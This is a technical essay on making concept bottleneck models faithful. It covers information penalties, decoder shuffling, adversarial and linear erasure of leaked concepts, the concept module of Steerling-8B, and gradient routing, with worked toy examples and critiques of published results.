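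A pure code also makes it clear what intervening on a concept means. The usual method, as Espinosa Zarlenga describes it, converts the desired concept value back into an activation by inverting the function that scores the concept. For a logistic score, a concept that is certainly present corresponds to an infinite activation, so the researcher has to pick some large number instead. If the code is impure, even a sensible number causes errors. Suppose the readout recovers both c and n from the toy coordinate c + 0.1n, and the input has c = 1 and n = 1. The encoder misses c and outputs 0.1. When a user corrects the coordinate to 1, the readout gets c right but n wrong.

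With a minimal model, the user can replace a code with gj(1), the centre of the codes for inputs that have the concept. If the penalty has worked, the codes for all those inputs follow the same distribution, so gj(1) is typical of what the encoder would have produced had it recognised the concept, and replacing the code destroys no other information. But a target that depends on unlabelled properties becomes harder to predict, which is why Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful.

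### Why the code needs noise

The information penalty works only if noise is added to the code. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) considers networks with no randomness and with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh. In these networks, the information that a layer carries about the input is infinite if the input is continuous, and a constant that does not depend on the weights if the input has finitely many possible values. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the same result for leaky ReLU, a common activation function made of two straight lines. These functions never map two different numbers to the same one, so they lose no information in exact arithmetic, and training cannot reduce the penalty.

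Suppose the nuisance n in the toy network now shifts the coordinate up by 0.1 when n = 1 and down by 0.1 when n = 0. If the encoder adds no noise, anyone who knows c can read n from the direction of the shift, so the coordinate carries a full bit of surplus (0.69 nats), and would do so even if the shift were only a millionth.

Adding normal noise with variance 1 typically moves the coordinate by about 1, while the two possible positions for each c are only 0.2 apart. The best guess of n from a single reading is then right only 54% of the time. For a small shift a, the information about n is close to a²/2 nats, which here is about 0.005. The penalty of the minimal model is also half the squared distance from the centre, or 0.1²/2 = 0.005. For small shifts, the penalty therefore almost equals the amount of information that leaks.

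The penalty overestimates the leakage for larger shifts. A shift of ±1 carries about 0.34 nats and incurs a penalty of 0.5. A shift of ±3 incurs 4.5, although a binary nuisance can never carry more than 0.69 nats. This is harmless if the aim is to remove the nuisance, but it means that the penalty in a trained network is only an upper bound on the leakage.

Without the penalty, noise would limit the code little, because an encoder can overcome it by making its outputs larger. A nuisance shift of ±10, for example, is easy to detect through noise of size 1. The codes for different concept values must also be far apart to remain distinguishable through the noise. If the codes for c = 0 and c = 1 centre on 0 and 1, a classifier can identify c correctly only 69% of the time, whereas centres at −3 and 3 allow 99.9%. The minimal model's penalty does not increase with this separation, because it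 measures each code from the centre for its own label. A standard information bottleneck with r(z) centred on 0 would add a penalty of 3²/2 = 4.5 nats to every example for storing one bit about the concept.

The protection can fail if many coordinates carry the same nuisance or if someone reads them without the noise. If the same nuisance shifts all 112 attribute coordinates in the bird data set by ±0.1, each coordinate reveals almost nothing about it, but a readout that averages them predicts it correctly about 85% of the time. The total penalty rises to 0.56 nats, so a designer who checked the sum would notice. Anyone who can read the encoder's output before the noise is added gets the exact value, and therefore the full bit.

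Almudévar and colleagues compared minimal models, which had noise of variance 1, with ordinary bottleneck models, which had none, so a difference in leakage could come from the penalty, the noise or both. Testing an ordinary bottleneck with the same noise would separate the two effects. I expect the penalty to matter, since an unpenalised encoder can raise its outputs above the noise, but this comparison doesn't measure how much.

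### Penalising everything the code says about the input

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, chose the broader penalty. In their models an image passes through a layer of features V, then the concept layer Z, then the readout. They maximise

I(V;Z) + I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z).

Two small additions to the network produce a mean and a standard deviation for each concept. The code is the mean plus noise with that standard deviation, so the noise level is learned, unlike in the minimal model.

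They turned this objective into two alternative losses. The first, the *bounded* loss, avoids estimating I(X;Z):

task loss + (1 − β)(concept loss − entropy of the concept code).

Galliamov and colleagues derived their bound from the fact that the concept layer cannot contain more information about the image than about the features it is computed from, so I(X;Z) is at most I(V;Z). Replacing I(X;Z) with I(V;Z) merges the penalty with the reward and leaves (1 − β)I(V;Z). The bound is valid, but it no longer contains a term that grows with the surplus. For β below 1, it still rewards information passing into the concept layer, though less strongly, and the entropy term even encourages the codes to spread out. The entropy term also destabilised training. Accuracy on the bird data set was only 0.608 until they stopped the term from adjusting the feature encoder, which raised it to 0.726.

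The second, the *estimator* loss, keeps the penalty explicit:

task loss + concept loss + β × (estimate of I(X;Z)).

The estimate compares how likely a code is given its own image with how likely it is given a random sample of other images. A code that is much more likely given its own image must carry a lot of information about that image.

The table shows target accuracy for some of the tested models. "Soft" models pass graded values to the readout, and "hard" models pass binary values. An autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another.

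| Data set | Model | Original | Bounded loss | Estimator loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | Soft, trained jointly | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| CUB | Hard, trained jointly | 0.650 | 0.654 | 0.655 |
| aPY (varied objects) | Soft, trained jointly | 0.797 | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| AwA2 (animals) | Soft, trained jointly | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.874 |
| AwA2 | Hard, trained independently | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
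| AwA2 | Autoregressive | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.879 |

Galliamov and colleagues' models outperform the originals on the birds, but several variants did worse on AwA2, where the hard, jointly trained model also lost about a percentage point of concept accuracy. The results therefore don't support their claim that the models consistently outperform the originals. The gain on birds is also small compared with the effect of longer training. Running the original soft model for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100 raised its accuracy from 0.708 to 0.795, and the new losses added a further 0.011 to 0.015.

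It is also doubtful that compression explains the gains. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.9 left accuracy on birds between 0.722 and 0.729, with no clear trend. Galliamov and colleagues tried no value below 0.1, so their tests do not separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of the noise and extra components that came with it. They also estimated the information in each layer and found that the ordinary bottleneck models compressed the image more than the penalised ones did. They suggest that ordinary models compress indiscriminately and lose useful information, while theirs keep what matters for the target. But a code can keep more information about the target by leaking, so higher accuracy is not evidence of purity here.

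Interventions provide better evidence. The penalised models improved steadily as more groups of predicted concepts were replaced with true ones, while the ordinary soft model's accuracy dipped partway through. One leakage score also fell from 4.7 to 2.0 for the soft model on birds, although Parisini and colleagues found that this score is well above zero even for models they consider free of leakage.

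A more targeted loss penalises task leakage directly. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates how much information each code carries about the target by placing a small bell curve on every sample, which makes the estimate smooth enough to train on. Sorting activations into bins would not work, because a small change in an activation usually leaves it in the same bin and so gives no gradient. The loss is the squared difference between the code's information about the target and the true concept's, so it penalises a code that carries too little information as well as one that carries too much. The method protects against the leakage that training rewards most, but it does not penalise nuisance information unrelated to the current target.

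### Shuffling decoders to strip hidden information

Another approach relies on a hidden message being useless to a reader who does not know the code. Cunningham tested it in a project called "distilled representations", using autoencoders that compress strings of 2n binary digits into n numbers. An extra loss pulled each number towards one of the first n digits. The other n digits had no assigned place, but the decoder still had to reconstruct them, so the autoencoders learned to encode them as small variations around the values for the first half, much as the toy coordinate c + 0.1n carries n.

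Cunningham trained eight such autoencoders, froze their decoders and trained a new encoder. A randomly chosen decoder reconstructed the strings in each training batch. All the decoders decoded the first half of the string in the same way, because the extra loss had fixed its meaning, but they decoded small variations differently. If half of them decode a shift of +0.1 as a 1 and the other half as a 0, no shift improves reconstruction on average.

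The new encoder quickly learned to pass on the first n digits but mostly failed to pass on the rest. Its reconstruction of the hidden half was consistently worse than guessing 0.5 for every digit. Cunningham found this strange, but a possible reason is that the frozen decoders still gave confident outputs in response to variations that no longer meant anything. Confident guesses that are wrong half the time have an average squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a constant guess of 0.5.

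The method also worked when the extra loss applied to fewer than one string in 50, so the intended code generalised from sparse labels. But the networks learned the assigned digits so much faster than the hidden ones that stopping training early would have had the same effect. Some configurations failed, including ones with weak encoders. According to Cunningham, the main risk is that separately trained networks might learn the same way of hiding information, in which case shuffling would not remove it.

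Follow-up experiments on the bird photographs, using bottleneck models built on a pretrained image classifier, suggest that this does happen. Jointly trained models identified about 70% of species, while models whose encoder had learned only the concepts identified about 40%, so the joint encoders were evidently passing on extra information. When true concept labels replaced the predicted ones, accuracy fell to about 15% for the joint models and about 30% for the others. Yet the readout of one joint model did nearly as well with codes from another, separately trained joint model as with codes from its own encoder. Both models had encoded the extra information in much the same way, mainly in the coordinates of concepts whose labels rarely vary.

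The shared starting network seems to explain much of this, because models trained from scratch did not share their hidden codes, though those models were also much less accurate. Some of the hidden information did not require a special code. A readout trained only on codes from a concept-only encoder became more accurate when it received codes from a joint encoder. The joint encoder had apparently learned to raise or lower concept values in ways that indicated the right species even when the concepts kept their ordinary meaning, and any decoder that uses the concepts in their ordinary sense will respond to those changes.

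Training a readout on codes from two encoders at once did not help either. It gave the same trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness to the labels as single models did. A small classifier identified with 82 to 98% accuracy which encoder had produced a code, so the readout could learn a separate interpretation for each encoder.

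## Giving everything else a separate channel

A pure code limits a network to the information in its labelled concepts. The input usually carries more information about the target, so I(Y;X|C) > 0, as when the biopsy labels leave out whether a cancer has spread. Espinosa Zarlenga calls such a set of concepts *incomplete*. For example, when the toy network's target is 1 if either c or n is 1, the label c leaves out 0.5 bits of this information, which the impure coordinate supplied through leakage.

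Espinosa Zarlenga expects most real concept sets to be incomplete, because labels cost money and designers cannot foresee every concept a later task will need. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a bottleneck model identified 47.6% of species. Adding 500 unlabelled activations to the layer raised this to 73.3%, and the model still predicted the concepts about as well. (Its training also included a loss that taught the readout to respond to corrected concepts.)

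These extra activations are a *side channel*. In a *hybrid* model like this one, the readout receives both the labelled and the free activations. A *residual* model instead adds two predictions, one from the concepts and one from the unrestricted input, so that the second can correct the first. In either model, information that the concepts leave out no longer has to pass through the concept coordinates. In the toy network, z1 can carry c and z2 can carry n.

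### How the free part can copy the concept

The task loss doesn't stop z2 from also carrying c. A copy may even help, because a purity penalty removes detail from the labelled coordinate, such as the network's confidence, and z2 can keep it. If the readout relies on the copy, correcting the labelled coordinate has little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga found that large hybrid models trained on the usual losses became almost entirely unresponsive to corrections when the concept set was incomplete.

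One of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage is that a concept's own coordinates should add as much information about the target, given the rest of the representation, as the concept's label adds given the other labels. The copied version of the toy network, whose target is c, fails this condition because z1 adds nothing about the target once you know z2, although the label alone determines the target.

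Fraser and Wielopolski's repulsive terms kept other colours out of red's coordinate, but here the concept has to stay out of all the other coordinates. One approach is to add a free channel and a loss that pushes its vectors to be orthogonal to the concept vectors, as in the concept bottleneck generative model, a 2024 design described by Madsen and colleagues. However, orthogonal vectors can still carry the same information. For example, if the concept vector is (1, 0) when the concept is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent, the free vector can be (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the same cases. The two vectors are orthogonal for every input, but each shows whether the concept is present.

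### Training against an adversary

A more direct method trains a second network, the *adversary*, to predict the concept from the free part, while the encoder learns to make it fail. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced a convenient way to do this in 2015, for image classifiers that had to ignore which data set a picture came from. Applied to a split representation, each training step works like this:

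1. The encoder turns the input into a labelled part and a free part.
2. The readout uses both parts to compute the output, which gives the task loss. The labelled part also has its own concept loss.
3. The adversary reads only the free part and outputs q, its probability that the concept is present. Its loss, La, is the same logistic loss that trains a concept coordinate, with q in place of p.
4. The adversary's weights change so as to lower La.
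5. The slope of La then passes back towards the encoder through a *gradient reversal* layer. This layer leaves activations alone on the way forward, but multiplies slopes by −λ on the way back. The encoder therefore changes so as to lower task loss + concept loss − λLa.

Suppose the adversary computes q as the logistic function of 2z, where z is one free coordinate. Two texts both have z = 0.5, so q is 0.73 for both, but only one mentions a country. The slope of the adversary's loss with respect to z is 2(q − c), which is −0.54 for the text that mentions a country and +1.46 for the other. Ordinary training would make the concept easier to read by raising z for the text that mentions a country and lowering it for the other, whereas reversal lowers z for the first and raises it for the second.

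The best possible adversary has an average loss of H(C|Zr), where Zr is the free part. Raising that loss lowers I(Zr;C), since I(Zr;C) = H(C) − H(C|Zr). A real adversary has a higher loss, so H(C) minus its loss is a lower bound on the information about C in the free part. This constrains the encoder less than the information bottleneck's penalty, which is an upper bound, because the encoder can push a lower bound to zero just by making its copy of the concept in the free part too complicated for this particular adversary.

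Elazar and Goldberg found this problem in 2018, when they tried to remove authors' demographic attributes from the representations of text classifiers. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, yet a newly trained classifier could still recover the attributes well above chance. Designers can use a larger adversary, train several at once, or update the adversary more often than the encoder. These changes make a hidden copy less likely but do not rule one out.

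Accuracy well below chance also shows that the adversary's input contains information about the concept. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, an adversary that is right 10% of the time has found as much information as one that is right 90% of the time, because reversing its answers gives 90% accuracy. In that case, the encoder has swapped the codes for "present" and "absent", and the adversary has not yet adapted. The two networks can repeat this cycle for a long time.

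### Correlation penalties and linear erasure

A correlation penalty avoids this contest. For a batch of B inputs with labelled parts k and free parts u, whose averages are μ and ν, it penalises the squared entries of the covariance matrix

(1/(B − 1)) Σ (k − μ)(u − ν)ᵀ.

This would penalise the perpendicular copy, because the two parts change sign together. But covariance depends on scale. If the encoder shrinks the copy to a hundredth of its size, the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000, and the readout can still recover the copy by multiplying it by 100. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation prevents this.

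*Linear erasure* removes the concept from activations that a network has already computed. For a yes-or-no concept, let δ be the difference between the average free vectors with and without the concept, m the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the free part. LEACE, the method that Naowarat and colleagues applied to BERT, then amounts to

z′ = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

This operation removes the difference between the two averages, making them equal. No linear classifier can then beat a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses. LEACE does this while changing the activations as little as possible on average. However, it is fitted to one set of activations, so the concept can return if the encoder trains further.

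Covariance penalties and linear erasure can both miss a copy of the concept that only a nonlinear function can read. Let a be a random bit unrelated to the concept, and let the free part contain a and a second bit that equals a when c = 0 and differs from it when c = 1. The pair is then (0, 0) or (1, 1) without the concept, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) with it. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so there is no covariance to penalise and nothing for LEACE to remove. A small nonlinear network can still read the concept perfectly by checking whether the two bits match. An adversary with a hidden layer has a better chance of detecting this copy because it could learn the same check.

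### When another property predicts the concept

Even a perfect adversary faces a limit when properties go together in the data. Suppose a concept C and another property D are each present half the time, and they agree on 90% of inputs. If the free part stores D, your remaining uncertainty about C is

−0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The free part therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about C, although the encoder never copied C into it. If the encoder computes the free part from D alone, the free part carries zero bits about C only if it stores nothing about D.

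An encoder that also knows C can do slightly better. It can store the value of D on every input where C and D disagree and on one in nine inputs where they agree, and store a blank on the rest. Each stored value then appears equally often with and without C, so the code carries no information about C. But it gives D for only one input in five, or 0.2 bits of D's 1 bit, which is the most any code can give without carrying information about C.

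Alternatively, the free part could store whether C and D *agree*. This also carries no information about C, and a readout can compute D exactly from both parts. But if a user intervenes to change C from 0 to 1, the free part still stores "agree", so the readout's value for D changes too. Correcting "mentions France" may then also change the network's representation of the city.

Exclusivity, as defined here, allows the free part to keep D but no extra information about C once D is known, so the target is I(Zr;C|D) = 0, not I(Zr;C) = 0. Designers can aim for this by giving the inputs on which C and D disagree nine times as much weight in the adversary's loss. D then no longer predicts C in the weighted data, so the adversary penalises only a separate copy of C. However, this weighting requires labels for D, and real text has many properties like D.

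### Dividing the hidden state of Steerling-8B

No list of concepts comes close to determining the next word of a text, so a language model needs a large free part. The company Guide Labs built one into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in hidden words a block at a time. For each token, its transformer produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers. A module placed just before the output layer divides this vector into three:

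h = k̂ + û + ε.

The labelled part, k̂, is a weighted sum of 33,732 learned vectors, one per named concept. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and is the model's estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. The discovered part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model finds for itself. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes thousands of these as new concepts that the model was never trained to acquire. The *residual*, ε, is the rest of h. The output layer is linear, so each word's score, or *logit*, is the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

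Steerling-8B reserves a weight for each concept, rather than a coordinate of h. With 33,732 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the concepts have to overlap, and none has a direction to itself. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues built all the discovered vectors from 256 shared directions, so û is confined to a small part of the space.

The automatic labels come from a library of named concepts. A language model attached about 500 million tags to 44 million passages, and clustering reduced the tags to these concepts. In a small human check, annotators looked at the words most typical of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they judged the list incoherent.

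The labels apply to whole passages, not single tokens. The model combines its estimates kt for the tokens of a passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k1)(1 − k2)(1 − k3)…

A logistic loss compares this with the label. The formula lets the model place a concept on a single word but doesn't force it to. In a passage of 150 tokens, an estimate of only 0.03 at every token gives a probability of 99%.

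A further reconstruction loss trains û to match what remains of h after subtracting the labelled part computed from the true labels. A second loss, for independence, penalises the covariance between k̂ and û. Madsen and colleagues also used *teacher forcing*, which replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones on some training steps. This reduces the opportunity for the word-prediction loss to push other information into the concept weights. They used the true concepts on every step at first, then on half the steps, and phased them out during a final 150 billion tokens of *mid-training*.

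The three parts always add up to h, so anything the independence loss removes from û can end up in ε, which the loss did not cover during pretraining. The measured dependence between k̂ and û rose sharply late in pretraining. Madsen and colleagues then added a second term for ε in mid-training, and the measured dependence fell by 19%.

They chose a linear penalty because the output layer is linear, which is a fair reason if the aim is to attribute logits to concepts. But a linear penalty does not establish exclusivity. Suppose the transformer writes a concept into h with strength 1 in half of the texts that contain it, 3 in the other half and 0 in texts without it. If the concept's vector has the average strength, 2, subtracting it from the texts with the concept leaves −1 or +1 in those texts and 0 in the rest. The leftover has zero covariance with the concept's presence, but it still identifies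 perfectly which texts contain the concept.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) tested an earlier version with probes. The probes read concepts better from the labelled part than from the rest, and this advantage held as models grew. This is good evidence that the labelled part contains the concepts, but weak evidence that only the labelled part does, since a concept that is easier to read there may still be readable from the rest.

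### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measured how much each part contributes to a word's logit, ignoring signs. Together, k̂ and û accounted for 0.876 of the total, and the residual for the rest. This figure combines the named concepts in k̂ with the discovered ones in û, so it does not show how much comes from the 33,732 labelled concepts, and a model could score 0.876 with nearly all of that share in û.

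Ignoring signs also inflates the concepts' share when their contributions cancel. If k̂ adds 50 to a logit, û subtracts 49 and the residual ε adds 9, the concepts' share is 99/108, or 92%, even though the residual contributes 9 of the logit's total of 10.

Removing the residual is a better test. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a residual, it did much worse than a model with one. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at 31%, compared with 36%.

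Ismail and colleagues' earlier design had no residual either, and its benchmark scores nearly matched those of ordinary models. The restriction to 256 directions may explain the difference, since a residual matters more when the discovered part is so narrow. In a separate comparison, the restriction lowered the share of the concepts from about 0.90 to 0.80.

The residual probably also helps explain why the module reduces performance so little. With the residual included, the output layer receives h unchanged, as in an ordinary model. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA 2 7B at 48.2 and DeepSeek 7B at 49.3, which used about twice the compute. That lead depends on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which Steerling-8B scores 44.4 against 13.1 and 17.4. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B has the lowest average of the three, at 52.9 against 54.0 and 54.6.

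These models also differ in their training data. The controlled evidence comes from training smaller models with and without the module. Madsen and colleagues describe the module's penalty as a small, fixed offset, but in their fitted curves the loss falls faster with compute when the module is present, so the penalty shrinks. They suspect that this is partly an artefact, because the concept library takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models. There is no sign in these results that the penalty grows with compute, but its size at 8 billion parameters is uncertain because the largest of these runs used about 250 times less compute than Steerling-8B.

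### Whether the labelled concepts are decorative

A forum post with the same title as the release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

A simple case gives this objection some support. Suppose the model has one concept, whose vector is the number 1, and no discovered part, and let h equal c. If the module detects the concept correctly, then k̂ = c and ε = 0. If it outputs a random number instead, then ε = c − k̂. The sum k̂ + ε is c in both cases, so the output is the same. Adding 1 to k̂ while leaving ε alone also raises the output by 1 in both cases, exactly as the attribution predicts. Steering and exact attribution would therefore both work even if the concept detector produced noise.

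Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B's detector, given one passage with a concept and one without, ranks them correctly 96.2% of the time, much better than chance, although the labels come from another network. Training also somewhat encourages the output layer to use the concepts, because it randomly drops parts of the residual and sometimes substitutes the true labels. Madsen and colleagues phased out those substitutions early when training a smaller model, and had a language model rate how well the concept vectors matched related words on a scale from 1 to 5. The score stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7. This suggests that the labels give the vectors their meaning, but it does not show that the model relies on the concept weights when it writes.

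Guide Labs has tested steering more thoroughly than suppression. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, added the vectors of 100 concepts while the model continued 20 prompts each. A language model judged the results, and the average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783. Quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Madsen and colleagues later scored 72 concepts from 0 to 2 on both measures and included ordinary prompting as a comparison:

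| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them. Some phases of mid-training then rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and for producing words typical of it. The later scores therefore partly measure how well the model learned to be steered. They show that users have a useful control for many named topics, but not that the model uses the same control when nobody is steering.

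Suppressing a concept could answer this more directly. If setting the concept's weight to zero removed it from the text, while zeroing comparable concepts did not, the model would have to be using that weight. Nguyen describes this intervention and illustrates it with a question about a landlord who keeps a deposit. The method that Madsen and colleagues describe also pushes the transformer's activations away from the concept in earlier layers and lowers the logits of words that match the concept's vector. Lowering the logits of words such as "landlord" would keep them out of the text regardless of where the model had stored the concept, so successful suppression would reveal little about exclusivity or use.

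An outside test found no benefit from choosing relevant concepts over random ones. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B to identify medical emergencies in 400 patient messages. It caught 51 of the 144 emergencies. On the cases doctors wrote for the study, it caught 47 and missed 85. Basu and colleagues then changed the weights of the 20 concepts most associated with successful detection. Surprisingly, the most effective setting was zero, which corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct detections. Zeroing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

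This is what you would expect if the concepts had no effect on the answers, but the test can't establish that. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, and Basu and colleagues classified its answers with a keyword search and chose the 20 concepts by activation statistics, not by name. They also generated the original answers by random sampling. Redrawing every answer with the same 36% chance of catching a hazard would turn about 30 misses into detections and about 30 detections into misses. The random-concept result is close to that, so much of the apparent effect of intervening may be chance. Running the unsteered model several times on the same messages would show how many answers change without steering.

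## Choosing which weights learn from which examples

The training methods described so far act on a network's activations, mostly through extra terms in the loss. Gradient routing instead restricts which parts of the network can learn from a given example. If only the weights that feed coordinate z1 learn from texts that mention a country, what the network learns about countries should collect in z1. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and later work has scaled it to models with billions of parameters. Most of that later work reserves weights for a whole subject, such as virology, rather than a subspace for a concept.

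### Masking the backward pass

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to find its slope with respect to every quantity in the network. Take a quantity v, and let u stand for each quantity that the network computes directly from v. Gradient routing calculates

slope at v = Σu αvu · (slope at u) · ∂u/∂v.

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks learning along a connection, and a negative α reverses it. The designer can choose different αs for each example, though in practice the αs depend only on the example's label. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction.

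Cloud and colleagues apply the αs as a mask m on the activations of a few layers. Their code replaces an activation vector z with

m·z + (1 − m)·stop(z),

where stop(z) has the same value as z but counts as a constant in the backward pass. The two parts add up to z, so the output does not change, but the slope passing back through each coordinate is multiplied by that coordinate's m.

Suppose an input x is 1 for texts that mention a country. The encoder computes z1 = a1x and z2 = a2x, with both weights starting at 0.2. The readout adds the two coordinates, so the output is 0.4, and the target is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to each weight is −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, an ordinary step raises both weights to 0.5 and the output to 1. With the mask (1, 0), a step raises only a1, to 0.5, and the output is 0.7. Further masked steps move a1 toward 0.8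 and leave a2 at 0.2.

At the end, z2 still equals 0.2 when the text mentions a country and 0 when it does not. Routing kept the encoder from learning any more about countries in z2, but the random starting weights had already put the concept there, so routing does not produce exclusivity by itself. The mask also does not stop the readout from learning, because the readout's weights come after it. I kept those weights fixed to simplify the sums, but in a real network they would keep learning to read the concept from z2.

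### Dividing a code between two groups of digits

Cloud and colleagues first tested routing on an autoencoder that compresses pictures of handwritten digits to 32 numbers. Digits 0 to 4 could train only the encoder's first 16 outputs, and digits 5 to 9 only the last 16.

Two penalties helped to separate the halves. An L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all 32 numbers in the code, pushes the code towards zero. The mask does not apply to this penalty, so for a picture of a 3 it pushes the second half of the code towards zero with no opposing push from the reconstruction loss. A correlation penalty discourages numbers in one half from departing from their averages on the same pictures as numbers in the other half.

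To check the split, Cloud and colleagues trained two extra decoders, which they call certificates. Each received only half of the code, and neither influenced the encoder. The table gives the reconstruction error per pixel for the decoder that received the second half, averaged over 20 runs. If the split succeeded, this error should be high for digits 0 to 4 and low for 5 to 9.

| Training | Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 |
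|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, separate main decoders | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| No routing or penalties, trained on 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| L1 penalty, no routing, trained on 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |

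The split needs both routing and the L1 penalty. With routing alone, the second half was either useless for all digits, which is hard to explain, or equally good for all of them. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9 also encodes 0 to 4 well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Blocking the other digits' gradients from half the code therefore does little to keep information about those digits out of it.

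In the last row, training on one group of digits with an L1 penalty works nearly as well as routing. Routing is more useful when the groups can't be separated so neatly. In a harder version, digits 0 to 4 could train the whole code, and a stronger L1 penalty on the second half still produced errors of 0.23 and 0.13.

Cloud and colleagues describe the separation as unnatural for this task and say it needs heavy regularisation. Other settings gave a less striking separation. The same approach worked on a classifier for 100 kinds of image, but accuracy fell substantially, and a brief check suggested that routing, rather than the penalty, caused the drop.

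For digits 0 to 4, the decoder that received the second half produced nearly the same picture every time, so that half contained almost no information about what those digits looked like. For 5 to 9, its output varied and resembled the real digits. Because of this difference, the second half still shows which group a digit belongs to. If the concept is "this digit is between 0 and 4", exclusivity therefore fails, even though the details of those digits are confined to the first half.

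### One coordinate for California

In a second experiment, Cloud and colleagues reserved a single coordinate while training a transformer language model with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was " California", they blocked the gradients through every coordinate of the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18 of 20.

They then compared this coordinate with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. The closest match was " California", followed by two variants of the word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona. The 300 closest tokens also included Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds, and some with no obvious connection, such as "villain" and "timeout". The model had learned to use the coordinate for many related words whose gradients were never masked.

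The coordinate also affected the output. Cloud and colleagues generated five passages normally and five while adding −30 to the coordinate after layer 10. The sign is negative because training happened to place California at the negative end. Four of the five steered passages mention California, often to the point of incoherence, while none of the normal ones do.

This is direct evidence that routing gradients can tie a concept to a chosen coordinate, and that the output responds to that coordinate. Purity is poor if the concept is California, but better if it is something like "American places". The experiment did not test exclusivity, which is doubtful because the mask applied only when the model had to *predict* the word. When a text had already mentioned California and the model was predicting something else, gradients flowed through every coordinate, so the model could learn to represent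 California in any of them. Deleting the chosen coordinate and checking whether the model could still write about California would have helped test this.

### Reserving weights for a body of knowledge

The digit and California experiments reserve part of a representation, but most other work on gradient routing reserves weights, usually in the feed-forward block of each transformer layer. This block computes the activations of hidden neurons from the residual stream, then adds a weighted sum of those activations back to the stream. A designer might reserve 64 of these neurons for virology, train them on virology texts and delete them afterwards.

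Each reserved neuron can write to every coordinate of the residual stream, so the neurons' contributions can point in any direction and overlap with everything else the model represents. A user therefore has no set of coordinates to read to find out whether a text is about virology, or to overwrite to change the answer. The usual test is whether the model becomes worse at predicting virology texts after the deletion, which measures the model's knowledge of virology, not where it represents virology as a concept.

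Successfully removing a body of knowledge is weak evidence that the corresponding concept is represented only in the chosen subspace. A model could lose the ability to predict Spanish text and still represent, throughout the residual stream, whether its input is Spanish, just as people who don't know any Hungarian can often recognise it.

In this section, only the experiments on digits, image classes and California test a chosen part of the representation. The larger experiments show whether routed learning stays in the weights designers chose, including when many labels are missing. This matters for subspaces too, since the same gradients train both, but none of these studies tested it for a subspace at scale.

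### How the reserved part absorbs unlabelled examples

If only half of the texts about a subject are labelled, filtering out that half still lets the model learn the subject from the rest. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from the unlabelled half also ends up in the reserved part, an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*.

They suggest it happens in three steps. Labelled examples create useful features in the reserved part. These features then improve the model's predictions on related unlabelled examples. Because those predictions are already good, little error remains to train the same features into the rest of the network.

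In the small network above, labelled texts have raised a1 to 0.8 and left a2 at 0.2. If the next text mentions a country but has no label, no mask protects a2. But the output is already 1, so the error is zero and a2 does not change.

Absorption is only partial if the two kinds of text alternate from the start. Every text raises a1, but only the unlabelled ones raise a2. With small steps, a1 gains 0.4 and a2 gains 0.2, so a third of the learning still goes to a2, which is the wrong place. Larger networks may not follow this ratio, but the result suggests that labels are most useful early in training, before the rest of the network has learned the concept.

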